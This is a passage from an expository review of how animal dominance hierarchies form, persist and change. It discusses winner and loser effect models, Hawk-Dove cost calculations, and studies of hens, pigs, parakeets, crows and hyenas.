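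The ranking has gaps partly because the animals do not know their opponents' records. In later models, animals could estimate an opponent's current ability, and linear hierarchies formed even when the estimates were inaccurate.

In *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, Kura, Broom and Kandler assumed that animals knew their opponents' current ability and let each animal choose its own threshold for giving up. For two animals that start out equal, only the difference between wins and losses matters. Suppose a win raises ability by 10% and a loss lowers it by 20%. An animal that is one loss behind has 73% of its opponent's ability, and one that is two behind has 53%. With a threshold of 0.6, an animal gives up when it is two behind, which takes about 3.5 fights on average.

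For any set of conditions, the model has one best threshold, and a population of animals that all use it is evolutionarily stable. The hierarchy then forms quickly, and afterwards no two animals attack each other at the same time, so the model produces deference as well as a ranking. However, an animal's payoff depends directly on its final fighting ability, so the model assumes that a winning record is valuable instead of deriving its value from food or offspring.

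In the model by Bonabeau and colleagues, each win adds a fixed amount to an animal's score, each loss subtracts a fixed amount, and the chance of winning rises along an S-shaped curve with the difference between the two animals' scores. In Charlotte Hemelrijk's DomWorld model, the size of the change depends instead on how surprising the result is. Suppose two animals each have a score of 15 and the largest possible change is 5. The winner of the first fight gains 2.5 points and the loser loses 2.5, so the winner has a 58% chance of winning the next one. If it wins again, the scores change by about 2.1 points; if it loses, they change by about 2.9.

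DomWorld also gives the animals positions in space. They stay near each other but fight when they get too close, and the loser flees. Frequent losers end up at the edge of the group and frequent winners near the centre. Animals of similar rank therefore meet more often than those far apart in rank, and van Haeringen and Hemelrijk expected this to make reversals less likely.

### Comparing the models with hens

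Lindquist and Chase (2009), in *Data-Based Analysis of Winner-Loser Models of Hierarchy Formation in Animals*, tested the rules of all three models against data from 14 groups of four hens. Observers had watched each group for 12 hours over two days and recorded every physical attack. Pecks made up 95% of the 7,257 attacks.

Bonabeau's curve had roughly the right shape. The best fit implies that one peck raises a hen's chance of making the next attack in that pair from 50% to about 55%, and ten unanswered pecks raise it to 86%. But hens with the better record attacked about 10 percentage points less often than the curve predicted. Dugatkin's rule had the same problem, and Hemelrijk's predicted a straight line, while the hens' results formed an S-shaped curve. None of the models reproduced the hens' tendency to peck the same opponent many times in a row.

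This test treated every peck as a separate contest, so a hen that pecked a retreating opponent 50 times counted as winning 50 times. Stamps's method, which scores contests by how they end, might count only one win. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk make a similar objection, since DomWorld simulates whole fights, and add that Lindquist and Chase left out the animals' positions in space.

To answer the criticism, they ran DomWorld 14 times, each time with four animals and 518 interactions, the average number in the hen groups. They also ran it without space, and then without winner and loser effects. In the last version, each animal kept a fixed score, taken from the end of a run of the full model.

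| | Hens | Full model | Without space | Without winner and loser effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interactions after which the hierarchy was linear | about 98% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Share of interactions that reversed the previous result in that pair | 2% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Share of interactions in runs of repeated attacks on one opponent | 49% | 52% | 28% | 48% |

Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk conclude that winner and loser effects and spatial structure together offer a plausible alternative to more sophisticated reasoning. The model's hierarchies were as linear as the hens', but this is weak evidence because the researchers had raised the intensity of aggression in the model until the two matched. All three versions of the model produced highly linear hierarchies, and the version without space produced the most linear. Space did make reversals rarer and repeated attacks more common,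 which brought the model closer to the hens' behaviour.

The full model still differed from the hens in some respects. Its longest run of attacks was 17, compared with about 120 in the hens, and only 9% of its reversals happened in the first 60 interactions, compared with 51% in the hens. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that the cage explains some of the difference, because a pecked hen could not get away.

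The version with fixed scores also bears on Landau's argument, because it shows that large differences in ability can produce an almost linear hierarchy without further learning. But earlier wins and losses had created the differences here, and animals that meet for the first time may differ much less.

### Does losing matter less in a group?

Almost all the evidence for winner and loser effects comes from animals tested in isolated pairs. Chase and colleagues found a significantly weaker loser effect in groups of cichlids than in isolated pairs, and no significant winner effect in either. Chase and Lindquist report that previous losers lost 87% of their later contests in isolated pairs but only 59% in groups of four, which was not significantly different from 50%.

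If this is true of most species, models that apply effects measured in pairs to whole groups will exaggerate their importance. But the 59% figure does not rule out an effect of losing in groups. It is fairly close to the average of two-thirds that Yan and colleagues found across species, so the 87% may be the more unusual figure. Even a modest effect could help produce a ranking if each animal has many contests.

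Franz, McLean and colleagues tested for winner and loser effects among male baboons at Amboseli. In *Self organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*, they reported the first evidence that such self-reinforcing processes operate in a wild population. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk cite further examples from groups of crabs and quail. The cichlid result is therefore a good reason to measure these effects within groups, but not to dismiss them.

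### How cycles disappear

Chase and Lindquist propose to explain linear hierarchies by changes in triads instead of by the traits or past results of individuals. They suggest that in small groups, every pair interacts and cyclic triads become transitive much faster than transitive triads become cyclic. The dominant member of a pair is whichever attacked most recently, so a single peck can make a linear hierarchy non-linear.

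To test whether these rules are sufficient, they simulated groups that started with random results. At each step, the program picked a triad. If it was cyclic, the program made it transitive with probability α, and if it was transitive, the program made it cyclic with probability β. In a group of three, the two kinds of change eventually balance, so the share of time the group spends in a linear order is:

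α ÷ (α + β)

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, for example, the group forms a linear hierarchy 83% of the time. Larger groups need a much smaller β because a single cycle makes the whole hierarchy non-linear. With α at 0.95, a group of five formed a linear hierarchy about 90% of the time when β was 0.008, and a group of seven needed a β of 0.002 to do as well.

The hens fit this description. Their 14 groups contained 56 triads, of which 15 became cyclic at some point. All but one of these later became transitive, and the exception appeared shortly before observation ended. A cycle lasted 5.2 interactions on average, whereas a transitive arrangement lasted 54.3 before changing into another arrangement of either kind. The median duration was about 2 minutes for cycles and 49 minutes for transitive arrangements.

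Some bias towards transitive triads would arise by chance. Reversing any one of the three relationships in a cycle makes the triad transitive, but only one of the three possible reversals in a transitive triad creates a cycle. Random reversals would therefore keep a triad transitive 75% of the time, the same proportion as if coin tosses decided each relationship. But they would change cyclic and transitive arrangements equally often, so chance can't explain why the hens' transitive arrangements lasted ten times as long.

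Cycles could be brief even if each hen paid attention only to her own opponent. To create a cycle in a transitive triad, the lowest-ranked hen has to attack the highest-ranked one. If the higher-ranked hen is the stronger fighter, or the lower-ranked hen habitually yields to her, she will probably peck back and restore the old order. Lindquist and Chase did find that hens often answered a reversal quickly with another. The hens may instead have noticed the cycles and acted to remove them, but that explanation is less simple.

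The two explanations make different predictions about pairs with similar records. Hens that recognise cycles should undo a reversal faster when it creates a cycle than when it leaves the triad transitive, while hens that respond only to the opponent should undo both kinds equally fast. Chase and Lindquist predict that animals can detect cycles but know of no experiment showing it. Their second rule describes how hen groups stay linear but does not yet explain why the hens behave this way. The only suitable data they knew of came from these 14 groups.

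### Using other animals' results

Watching others fight can settle some of the relationships that an animal's own contests leave undecided. In 2001, Dugatkin extended the earlier model so that animals watching a fight revised their view of both fighters. Watching alone did not produce a complete ranking, but watching combined with a loser effect made all four positions clear. In the original model, two animals that had both lost would both retreat. In the extended model, if each has seen the other's losses, the one with the better record can attack and the other yield.

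Strauss and colleagues conclude that animals respond to contests among other group members, and that this makes hierarchies more linear. The experiments on transitive inference in hens, jays and cichlids show that some species have the abilities this requires. It is harder to tell how much animals use information from others' contests in ordinary groups.

In *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018) used records of 172 groups from 85 species to examine whether animals attacked all lower-ranked group members about equally or concentrated on some of them. They compared each group with simulations in which animals attacked anyone ranked below them, with varying amounts of random aggression mixed in.

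This simple pattern was enough to account for 77% of the groups, including one of mule deer. In 13%, animals concentrated their attacks on those ranked just below them, as in one group of monk parakeets. In 9%, including a group of vervet monkeys, they concentrated their attacks on those far below them, a pattern Hobson and colleagues call bullying. Different groups of the same species sometimes followed different patterns.

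To follow the simple pattern, an animal needs to know only which group members it outranks, and it could remember that from its own contests. It seems to need more detailed information about rank to single out close rivals or the lowest-ranked animals. Hobson and colleagues tested this by simulating groups of ten in which each animal responded only to its own wins and losses. With realistic winner and loser effects, fewer than 2% of the groups concentrated on close rivals and at most 2.3% bullied the lowest-ranked animals.

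The extra information could come from visible signs of rank, as Hobson and colleagues note, rather than from memories of other animals' fights. Spatial structure could also produce some of these patterns. In DomWorld, animals of similar rank meet more often, so they could fight each other more often without knowing anyone's rank. Spatial structure would not explain bullying, however. The study describes how animals behave once they have ranks, so it can't show that information about rank helped to create the ranking.

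The evidence supports a combination of causes. Ability makes some ranks more likely than others, but the cichlid groups show that the same animals can end up in a different order. Winner and loser effects can turn early luck into lasting differences. They best explain how a ranking could form among equals, although their strength in real groups is uncertain. Animals can also use information about others' contests to settle relationships that these effects leave open. *The establishment and maintenance of dominance hierarchies* (Tibbetts, Pardo-Sanchez and Weise, 2022) also describes several interacting influences, including individual traits, conventions and self-organising social processes.

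Researchers still do not know how much each of these causes matters, because very different processes can produce the same final ranking. To separate them, researchers need to know the order of the contests, but most published records give only the totals for each pair. Only 18 of the 436 datasets in *DomArchive* preserve the order.

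## How much fighting a settled ranking saves, and for whom

Animals usually have to fight to form a ranking, and they benefit only later, if it lets them settle disputes without fighting. Pagel and Dawkins (1997), in *Peck Orders and Group-Size in Laying Hens*, compared the arrangement to a futures contract, in which two parties fix the terms of a later exchange. Two hens fight once, and the result decides which of them gives way from then on. In their model, this benefits the hens only if the same two are likely to meet repeatedly, because otherwise they avoid too few later fights to make up for the first one.

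### How many meetings it takes

The Hawk-Dove game with V = 4 and C = 10 gives an idea of how often two animals must meet before a ranking benefits them as a pair. Without a ranking, they average 1.2 each per meeting, or 2.4 between them. If they fight to settle which is dominant, the winner gains 4 and the loser loses 10, which leaves the pair at −6, or 8.4 worse than an ordinary meeting. In each later meeting the dominant animal takes the prize and the subordinate yields, so the pair gets 4, which is 1.6 more than without a ranking. It takes 5.25 such meetings to make up the 8.4, so the pair is better off after six.

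Whenever C is larger than V, the number of later meetings the pair needs is:

(C ÷ V)² − 1

If an injury does five times as much harm as the prize does good, the pair needs 24 later meetings to make up for the first fight. The first fight does more harm, and there is also less to save, because unranked animals with so much to lose would fight in only 4% of their meetings. This assumes that settling the relationship takes a real fight. If the weaker animal can see that it is weaker and yields at once, the ranking benefits the pair from the first meeting onward.

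Animals may also fight for rank when they would do better without one. Suppose two equal animals will meet twice more, and whichever wins today will take the prize both times. Winning is now worth 12 instead of 4. That is more than the 10 an injury costs, so both should attack. They then average 1 each over the three meetings, compared with 3.6 if no ranking were possible. The totals below include the first fight:

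| Later meetings | Winner | Loser | Average with a ranking | Average without a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | −10 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 24 | −10 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 28 | −10 | 9 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 84 | −10 | 37 | 25.2 |

Pairs that meet between two and five more times would therefore form a ranking that leaves them worse off on average, so a ranking's existence is not evidence that it saves anything.

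### What the loser gets

Only the winner of the first fight gains from a settled ranking. In each ranked meeting the dominant animal gets 4 and the subordinate gets 0, which is less than the 1.2 it averaged without a ranking. The loser never catches up, however long the ranking lasts. Both animals can expect to gain from a ranking only before the first fight, when neither knows which will win.

The subordinate still does best to yield, since attacking an opponent that will fight back averages −3. It would have more reason to attack if a single win could reverse the ranking. Pagel and Dawkins conclude that winners and losers both benefit, because both avoid harmful contests in future. In this example, both do benefit compared with fighting at every meeting, but the loser does not benefit compared with the ordinary mix of attacking and yielding.

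Real subordinates may get less than 0, because dominant animals often keep pecking or biting them. If this lowers the subordinate's payoff by 1 at each meeting, the pair gains only 0.6 per ranked meeting and needs 14 such meetings to break even. The subordinate still does better by yielding than by fighting.

The fighting that produces a ranking can also harm some animals more than others. In the simulations by Leimar and Bshary, nearly all pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, so most of the damage came early in the season. Low-ranked or middle-ranked animals suffered the most damage, depending on the conditions, although the top animals benefited most from the ranking. Damage also tended to be greater when the top animals took a larger share of the reproduction.

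### Small flocks and large ones

In the Hawk-Dove example, a pair needs seven meetings, one to fight and six to make up for what they lost in the fight. If a hen has equally many disputes with every flockmate, she reaches that point after 63 disputes in a flock of 10 and after 833 in a flock of 120. Pagel and Dawkins therefore expect pecking orders in small groups. In species that usually live in large groups, they expect signals of status or fighting ability to evolve instead, because an animal can respond to such a signal without knowing the individual that has it.

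Golden-crowned sparrows seem to judge strangers by their plumage and familiar flockmates by what they already know about them. Strauss and Shizuka (2022), in *The dynamics of dominance*, describe an experiment that enhanced the head plumage with which these birds signal dominance. The change affected dominance between strangers but not between familiar flockmates.

Pagel and Dawkins also argue that a loser effect alone cannot replace a ranking, because an animal must recognise individuals or categories of status as well as follow its own record of wins and losses. The Hawk-Dove payoffs suggest one reason. If every animal that has lost a fight yields to everyone, a loser that ignores its defeat can take the whole prize from other losers without a fight, getting 4 instead of 2. Selection would therefore favour ignoring defeats. Winner and loser effects did produce deference in *A Game-Theoretical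 Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, but the animals in that model also knew their opponents' current ability.

Evidence from laying hens gives some support to the prediction about group size. In *Social discrimination and aggression by laying hens in large groups* (2003), researchers placed hens one at a time in a barred cage beside either their own flock or an unfamiliar flock of the same size. They used 16 hens from flocks of 10 and 16 from flocks of 120, and tested each hen on four days.

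| | Flocks of 10 | Flocks of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with an attempted fight, familiar hen | 18.8% | 0% |
| Tests with an attempted fight, unfamiliar hen | 56.3% | 4.7% |
| Tests with any aggression, familiar hen | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Tests with any aggression, unfamiliar hen | 85.9% | 42.2% |

Hens in small flocks were much more aggressive towards strangers than towards flockmates. Hens in large flocks showed no sign of telling the two apart, so they probably had no pecking order based on individual recognition. In the large flocks, but not the small ones, the hens that approached a caged hen and behaved aggressively were heavier than she was and had larger combs. This suggests that hens in large flocks judged her by her appearance.

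Pagel and Dawkins's explanation is that learning relationships with 119 other hens is not worth the effort, but the same results would appear if hens could not remember that many. A better test would keep the flock at 10 but replace its members often. Hens could then remember all their flockmates but would not be with any of them for long, so the model predicts that they would put less effort into settling a ranking.

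Evidence on the total amount of aggression is less clear. *Decreasing aggressions with increasing group size in young domestic fowl* (2003) followed 12 marked birds in each flock of 15, 30, 60 or 120, with the same space per bird. In larger flocks, the marked birds gave fewer pecks and threats but received more. Every peck has one giver and one receiver, so the average number given and the average number received must be equal across a whole flock, and the marked birds cannot have been typical. Their marks may have attracted attacks, or most birds in a large flock may be tolerant while a few attack everyone. In either case, counting only the pecks that marked birds gave would make large flocks look more peaceful than they were.

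Pigs may also be less aggressive in large groups. Brajon, Ahloy-Dallaire and colleagues (2021), in *Social status and previous experience in the group as predictors of welfare*, studied pregnant sows in groups of up to 91 on a farm in Quebec. In the first two hours after mixing, high-ranking sows took part in roughly five to seven hostile acts an hour. An earlier study recorded about 9.5 in groups of 26 and 11.5 in groups of six, but those sows were younger and had less space.

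### Why fighting falls after animals meet

If rankings save fighting, animals that have just met should fight a lot at first and less once they have settled their relationships. Briefer Freymond, Briefer and colleagues (2013) saw this in breeding stallions at the Swiss National Stud (*Pattern of Social Interactions after Group Integration*). They released five stallions together onto a large pasture in 2009 and eight in 2010. Before the fourth day, each horse took part in 8.9 hostile interactions an hour in the first group and 5.3 in the second, and afterwards the rates fell to 1.2 and 1.6.

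The researchers also ranked the stallions once a month by putting a bucket of carrots between each pair. They concluded that the hierarchy took two or three months to become stable, which would mean that aggression fell long before the ranking settled. But the stallions may well have settled most of their relationships in the first few days. The first test came a month after release, and the later changes were small. Across both groups, only one pair clearly swapped places between the first month and the third, and most of the other changes separated horses that had tied.

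Other causes could have produced the same fall. These stallions had lived in separate stables, and the excitement of open contact may have worn off. Four of them were in both groups, and in 2010 these four had fewer hostile interactions than the newcomers, but also fewer friendly ones. That looks more like a general effect of having lived in a group than an effect of settled ranks. Tiredness is a less likely explanation for the fall in aggression over the first few days, because play and mutual grooming increased at the same time.

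The sows in Quebec also fought less after two days. Fights per sow fell from 0.88 an hour on the day of mixing to 0.15, and a month later fights were rare. Yet most pairs had probably never fought, because sows that fought at all had about 3.5 fights each in the first four hours, and every sow had at least 43 penmates. So the fall cannot be the result of each pair settling its relationship with a fight. Some sows may have yielded because they could see that an opponent was larger, or because losing to another sow had lowered their estimate of their own fighting ability, as in Perkes and Laskowski's simulation.

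Two comparisons suggest that knowing particular opponents reduces fighting. About 70% of the sows had been in the same group during their previous pregnancy, and on the day of mixing these sows had 0.67 fights an hour, compared with 0.88 for newcomers. The returning sows also received more one-sided bites and threats in the first two hours, which Brajon and colleagues interpret as quick reminders of an existing relationship. The caged hens provide stronger evidence. Hens from small flocks attempted fights with strangers three times as often as with flockmates, so they had not become peaceful in general. But both comparisons show an effect of familiarity, which might reduce fighting even between animals with no settled ranking.

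### Does an early fight pay off?

In *Social network properties predict chronic aggression in commercial pig systems*, Foister, Doeschl-Wilson and colleagues (2018) recorded all aggression for 24 hours in 78 newly mixed pens of growing pigs, almost all with 15 pigs. In each pen they looked for the largest set of pigs in which every pig had clashed with every other. The larger this set was, the fewer injuries the pigs had three weeks later.

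Foister and colleagues had adjusted for the total number of clashes, so the difference lay in how those clashes were spread among the pigs. This fits Pagel and Dawkins's argument, since a pig that has clashed with one penmate many times has still settled only one relationship. But the researchers did not control which pigs clashed, so pigs that were easier to keep together might have both mixed more widely on the first day and fought less later.

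Brajon and colleagues' results show how the costs and benefits can differ within a group. They sorted the sows by their results in six hours of observation over the first three days:

| | Share of sows | Injuries one day after mixing | Injuries after 26 and 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won more fights than they lost | 29% | Intermediate | Fewest |
| Won some, but no more than half | 25% | Most | Intermediate |
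| Lost every fight | 23% | Fewer than the winners | Among the most |
| Had no fights | 23% | Fewest | Among the most |

Sows that avoided fighting had by far the fewest injuries on the first day. At 26 days, their odds of having a worse injury score were three times those of the sows that had mostly won, and at 84 days they were still more than twice as high. A month after mixing, low-ranking sows also received more one-sided bites and threats. So yielding did not give these sows the lasting protection from harm that it gives in the Hawk-Dove game.

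Avoiding fights may still have been the best choice for these sows. They weighed less than the winners, and sows that had fought and lost every time later had about as many injuries as they did. The benefit came from winning, which a light sow could not count on. Winners also tended to reach the automatic feeder earlier in the day, although it enclosed one sow at a time, so others could not steal her food. Brajon and colleagues found no difference in how many piglets the sows had.

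### What happens when a group is disturbed

Schjelderup-Ebbe suggested that hierarchies regulate conflict. If so, disturbing a hierarchy should increase conflict and harm. Strauss and Shizuka point out that if instability often does little harm, this would count against the idea that stable hierarchies evolved to limit conflict. They distinguish three kinds of instability, each of which can happen without the others. Animals may join or leave the group, the remaining animals may change their order, or the pattern of aggression may become less consistent, with more cycles and uncertain relationships.

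In *Elevated aggression is associated with uncertainty in a network of dog dominance*, Silk, Cant and colleagues (2019) ranked 27 dogs in a free-living pack in Rome by which of them behaved submissively to which. Relationships were least predictable between dogs in the middle of the ranking that were close in rank but not next to each other. Aggression was also more frequent in the middle, and between dogs of similar rank. Silk and colleagues suggest that uncertainty removes some of the benefit of a hierarchy for animals in the middle, which may be an unavoidable part of moving up.

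The middle-ranked dogs were mostly subadults, though, and young dogs of similar ability might be both more aggressive and less predictable. Frequent fights could also cause uncertainty instead of resulting from it. Aggression also increased towards the top of the ranking, where uncertainty explains it less easily. The dogs there may have had more to compete for.

In an experiment reported in *Effects of a short-term removal of the dominant male on vocalization*, Aota, Takano and Izawa (2025) kept ten young male large-billed crows in two groups of five and removed the top-ranked male for 24 hours. The second-ranked male gave about 15 times as many of the calls that seem to signal dominance, but the researchers found no clear change in aggression. With so few birds, they could have missed a moderate increase.

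Even a larger experiment might have found no increase in fighting. A group of five crows has ten pairwise relationships, and removing the top crow ends four of them but leaves the other six unchanged. If each relationship is a separate agreement about who yields, the remaining birds have no new disputes to settle and would fight more only if the top crow's absence gave them something new to fight over. This may be why removing dominant male cichlids made the subordinates more aggressive in an earlier experiment that Aota and colleagues cite, since those fish could gain a territory and young crows do not hold territories.

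A bird that returns after an absence disturbs the group more, because it may no longer agree with the others about who should yield. In *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, van der Marel, Francis and colleagues (2026) tested this with captive monk parakeets by removing one bird at a time from three groups and returning it after eight days. They recorded more than 118,000 aggressive acts across these groups and one undisturbed group.

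Total aggression did not change significantly, but much more of it was now aimed at the reintroduced birds. In the first three days after their return, these 15 birds received an average of 533 attacks each, while birds of similar rank had received 218 in the three days before. A group typically produced about 1,700 attacks in three days, so a single reintroduced bird received nearly a third of them. About as many flockmates attacked it as had attacked the birds of similar rank, but each flockmate attacked more often. Birds that had mostly attacked others before their removal were now mostly the victims, and an earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that none of them regained its old rank.

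These results count against the idea that any disturbance makes a whole group more aggressive. They fit the narrower idea that animals fight when a particular relationship is unsettled, since the returning bird's relationships were the ones in doubt. But the parakeets' aggression included threats and displacements as well as attacks that could injure, so the total could have stayed the same while escalated fights became more common. Also, 533 attacks on one bird may do more harm than the same number spread over a group. Researchers would need to compare injuries, body condition or survival to find out whether the instability did little harm.

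The parakeets also show that aggression can remain frequent under a settled ranking. The two groups of 11 birds averaged more than 90 aggressive acts per hour of observation. Most of these may have been brief displacements, in which one bird moved and another took its place, but a ranking that takes so much aggression to maintain saves less than the Hawk-Dove example suggests.

Even good evidence that rankings reduce fighting would not show that they evolved for that purpose. Each animal could be competing for priority and yielding when an attack is likely to fail, with fewer fights as a by-product.

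## How rankings go out of date

A ranking can go out of date for four reasons. An animal may grow stronger or weaker or, in species that fight in coalitions, gain or lose allies. Either change can alter which animal would win a fight. Animals may also forget earlier results, including some that may still be accurate. Finally, members may join, leave or die, and a death can move survivors up a place without changing any relationship between them.

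### How long animals remember an opponent

Silveira, de Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Agonistic Behavior Is Affected by Memory in the Dusky Damselfish Stegastes fuscus*, tested memory in a territorial reef fish. Two fish of similar size saw each other through glass for ten minutes a day over five days. The next day, half of the 58 pairs met again, while the other fish faced strangers. Each fish then had one more test after 5, 10 or 15 days. The fish displayed less aggressively toward familiar opponents than toward strangers on the day after the training and again five days later, but there was no clear difference at 10 or 15 days.

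The difference disappeared because the fish became less aggressive towards strangers, while their behaviour towards familiar opponents hardly changed, so this is not clear evidence of forgetting. With only 8 to 11 pairs in each group, the later tests could also have missed a moderate difference. And because the glass kept the fish from fighting, the experiment tested whether they remembered an opponent, not whether they remembered the result of a fight.

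Crayfish learn an opponent's face during a fight and remember it for at least 24 hours, according to *Crayfish Recognize the Faces of Fight Opponents*. The paper also cites evidence that memory of an opponent can affect a crayfish's aggression for up to two weeks. Winner effects in crayfish and lobsters also last one to two weeks, according to *Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters*, so researchers need to test each animal against strangers as well as its old opponent to tell the two effects apart. Separating the animals complicates these tests, because crayfish kept alone fought for longer than those kept together. In one species of crab, subordinates seem to remember better than dominants do. This would help a ranking last, since subordinates are the ones that have to yield.

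Forgetting an opponent does not necessarily change who dominates. In the cichlid experiment that Chase and Lindquist describe, isolated pairs usually settled on the same dominant fish after two weeks apart, although forgetting may have made them fight again.

The evidence from birds is less direct. Monk parakeets that returned to their flock after an absence failed to regain their old ranks. Van der Marel and colleagues took this to mean that recent interactions mattered more than the birds' own characteristics or their longer history together. The flock may have forgotten the absent bird, or remembered it and stopped yielding to it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing how a flock treats a returning member and a stranger.

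### When forgetting outpaces new contests

Bonabeau's model, in which scores rise with wins and fall with losses, also includes forgetting. After each round, every score shrinks by a fixed share, μ, which moves the animals back towards equality.

Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, calculated how often animals must fight to keep a hierarchy. Suppose two animals fight with probability ρ in each round. The winner gains one point, the loser loses one, and both scores then shrink by 10%. With the curve Lacasa and Luque used as their main example, a fight doubles a small lead on average, because the leader is slightly more likely to win. Over a whole round, the average change is:

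new lead = old lead × (1 + ρ) × (1 − μ)

If the animals fight in 5% of rounds, a small lead shrinks by 5.5% per round and the hierarchy disappears. If they fight in 20% of rounds, it grows by 8% per round until it levels off. The two processes balance when they fight in one round out of nine, or about 11%. In a large group, the critical rate for each animal is:

2μ ÷ (1 − μ)

This is 22% when scores shrink by 10% per round and 50% when they shrink by 20%. If scores shrink by more than a third per round, no hierarchy can form, even if every animal fights in every round.

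Malarz, Stauffer and Kułakowski simulated a variant of the model in *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph* and found the same competition between fighting and forgetting. When they enlarged the group but kept the total number of fights constant, each animal fought less often, and slower forgetting was enough to erase the hierarchy. In groups of more than about 175, the rate of forgetting needed to erase the hierarchy also depended on how unequal the animals were at the start.

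A group that seldom fights has a weaker hierarchy, but physicists have disagreed about whether the hierarchy disappears suddenly as fights become rarer. In *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, Stauffer simulated the original model and found that inequality rose smoothly as animals met more often. Lacasa and Luque's sharp threshold comes from equations for the average animal, which leave out positions in space.

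The animals in the model fight whenever they meet. If subordinates in a settled ranking yielded instead, and yielding did not update the scores, the scores would fade until fighting started again. Real groups may avoid this cycle through brief threats and bites. Brajon and colleagues interpreted these as reminders among sows that already knew each other.

### When a weaker animal stays on top

The animals in Bonabeau's model differ in ability only through their records. Pósfai and D'Souza (2018), in *Talent and experience shape competitive social hierarchies*, also gave each animal a fixed talent that adds to its score in every contest. They found that a less talented animal can stay above a more talented one if past results have enough influence.

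Suppose forgetting is half as strong as it would have to be to erase a hierarchy between two equal animals, and one animal is strong enough to win 62% of contests when neither has a record. If the weaker animal builds up an early lead, the model settles into a state where the weaker one wins 96% of contests. This reversed order remains stable until the stronger animal is strong enough to win 74% of contests without records. Beyond that point, only the order based on strength is stable. A subordinate could therefore grow stronger for some time with no lasting effect on its rank, then abruptly overtake its rival.

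Pósfai and D'Souza describe a trade-off in which giving past results more influence makes the dominant animal win more reliably, but also makes a mistaken order more likely to last. Their equations model average changes, so they leave out the lucky runs that might let the stronger animal recover sooner.

In the model, one animal's death can reverse the order of two others in larger groups. Each place in the ranking gives an advantage that a lower-ranked animal must overcome with talent. Suppose this advantage is 1.5 per place, and three neighbours in the ranking have talents of 5, 6 and 7 from top to bottom. The lowest is more talented than the highest by 2, but it is two places down and would need a lead of more than 3 to overtake. If the middle animal dies, the lowest is only one place down and needs a lead of more than 1.5, so it overtakes.

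Pósfai and D'Souza simulated groups of 100 in which a newcomer replaced a randomly chosen member at each step. Removing a member led to rank reversals only when talent and past results both had substantial influence on contests, and the theory puts the maximum frequency at about 29% of removals. Under the same conditions, talent rose with rank across the whole group, but the animal directly above any given member was more often than not less talented, because a talented newcomer tends to climb until it gets stuck just below a slightly less talented animal.

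Some real groups may lie in this middle range. Pósfai and D'Souza cite an experiment in which Tung and colleagues built groups of captive macaques by adding one animal at a time. The correlation between rank and time in the group was 0.61, so early arrivals usually ranked higher.

### Moving up without overtaking anyone

A hyena ranked fifth can move up to fourth either by overtaking the hyena above her, which reverses their relationship, or because a higher-ranked hyena dies. Biologists call the first kind of change active and the second passive. After a passive change, every remaining pair still has the same dominant member, so updating the ranking only requires removing the dead hyena and renumbering those below her.

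*Demographic turnover can be a leading driver of hierarchy dynamics* (Strauss, 2023) compared how much spotted hyenas changed rank through births, deaths, arrivals and departures with how much they changed rank by overtaking one another. The data came from four groups in Kenya between 1988 and 2018, and covered 350 hyenas whose whole time in the group was recorded, a median of two years. Births, deaths, arrivals and departures moved a hyena by an average of 5.7% of the hierarchy, while overtaking moved it by 1.0%. In a group of 30, that is roughly 1.7 places and 0.3 places.

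The passive changes tended to push hyenas down. A young hyena takes the place just below its mother and above its older siblings, so each birth lowers everyone ranked below the mother. High-ranking females also have more offspring, so more newcomers enter near the top. In Strauss's simulations, the general decline appeared only when both rank was inherited and high rank led to more offspring. The top female was an exception because no one can inherit a place above her.

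The 1.0% figure probably understates how often hyenas overtake each other. Strauss measured net movement, so a hyena that overtook a rival and later fell back would seem not to have moved. Many of the 350 hyenas also had little time to overtake anyone.

Rank changes differently in other animals. Strauss cites research in which Tibetan macaques tended to rise in rank over their lives, and a study in which female savannah baboons fell with age because others overtook them. Most male hyenas leave the group they were born in. According to *The legacy of privilege*, they enter their new group at the bottom and rise gradually, but remain below the hyenas born there.

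### When allies decide rank

A hyena can overtake a rival without becoming a better fighter. Strauss and Shizuka describe lower-ranking females that rise with a coalition's support. Scientific American reports that researchers saw smaller hyenas come to dominate larger ones and severely wounded hyenas come to dominate healthy ones. PBS's *For Hyenas, Climbing the Social Ladder is Easier with Friends* describes a female, Waffles, who fought her way to the top with a group of loyal allies.

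In species where allies help each other in contests, a past victory is evidence of how much support an animal had as well as how well it fought. If an important ally dies, the old result may no longer predict the next contest well, even though neither opponent has changed. A rival that judges an opponent only by size or health would miss the loss of support.

### When a subordinate should challenge

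Suppose a subordinate has grown stronger and faces a dominant that always fights. If the subordinate yields, it gets 0. If it attacks, it wins the prize V with probability p and otherwise suffers an injury that costs C. Attacking is better than yielding if:

p × V − (1 − p) × C > 0

which means:

p > C ÷ (V + C)

With V = 4 and C = 10, the subordinate should fight only if it has at least a 71% chance of winning. One with a 70% chance should still yield, so a ranking can persist after the subordinate has become the stronger animal.

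The threshold falls if a victory reverses the relationship and secures later prizes too. If it secures n prizes in total, the subordinate should attack when p is greater than C ÷ (nV + C):

| Prizes secured by winning | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 11% |

If two animals will meet many more times, even a clearly weaker one may have reason to challenge the other. But Masure and Allee saw no reversals among 13 hens in 60 days.

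The calculation leaves out several things that discourage challenges. It assumes that one victory settles the relationship permanently, but if the defeated animal can fight back the next day, victory secures fewer prizes and the threshold rises towards 71%. A subordinate may also be unsure of its chances, and an injury may weaken it in contests with other animals.

Waiting can also be valuable. Suppose the dominant animal is old, and a subordinate that waits can expect to get five of the next ten prizes anyway. It should challenge only if its chance of winning is above 33%, instead of 20%. If a defeated challenger also loses its place as successor, the threshold rises to 60%. Strauss notes that selection for risky challenges is likely to be weaker in species whose members rise by outliving others. Among hyenas, where births push most females down, the benefit of overtaking a rival tends to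 wear off, except at the very top.

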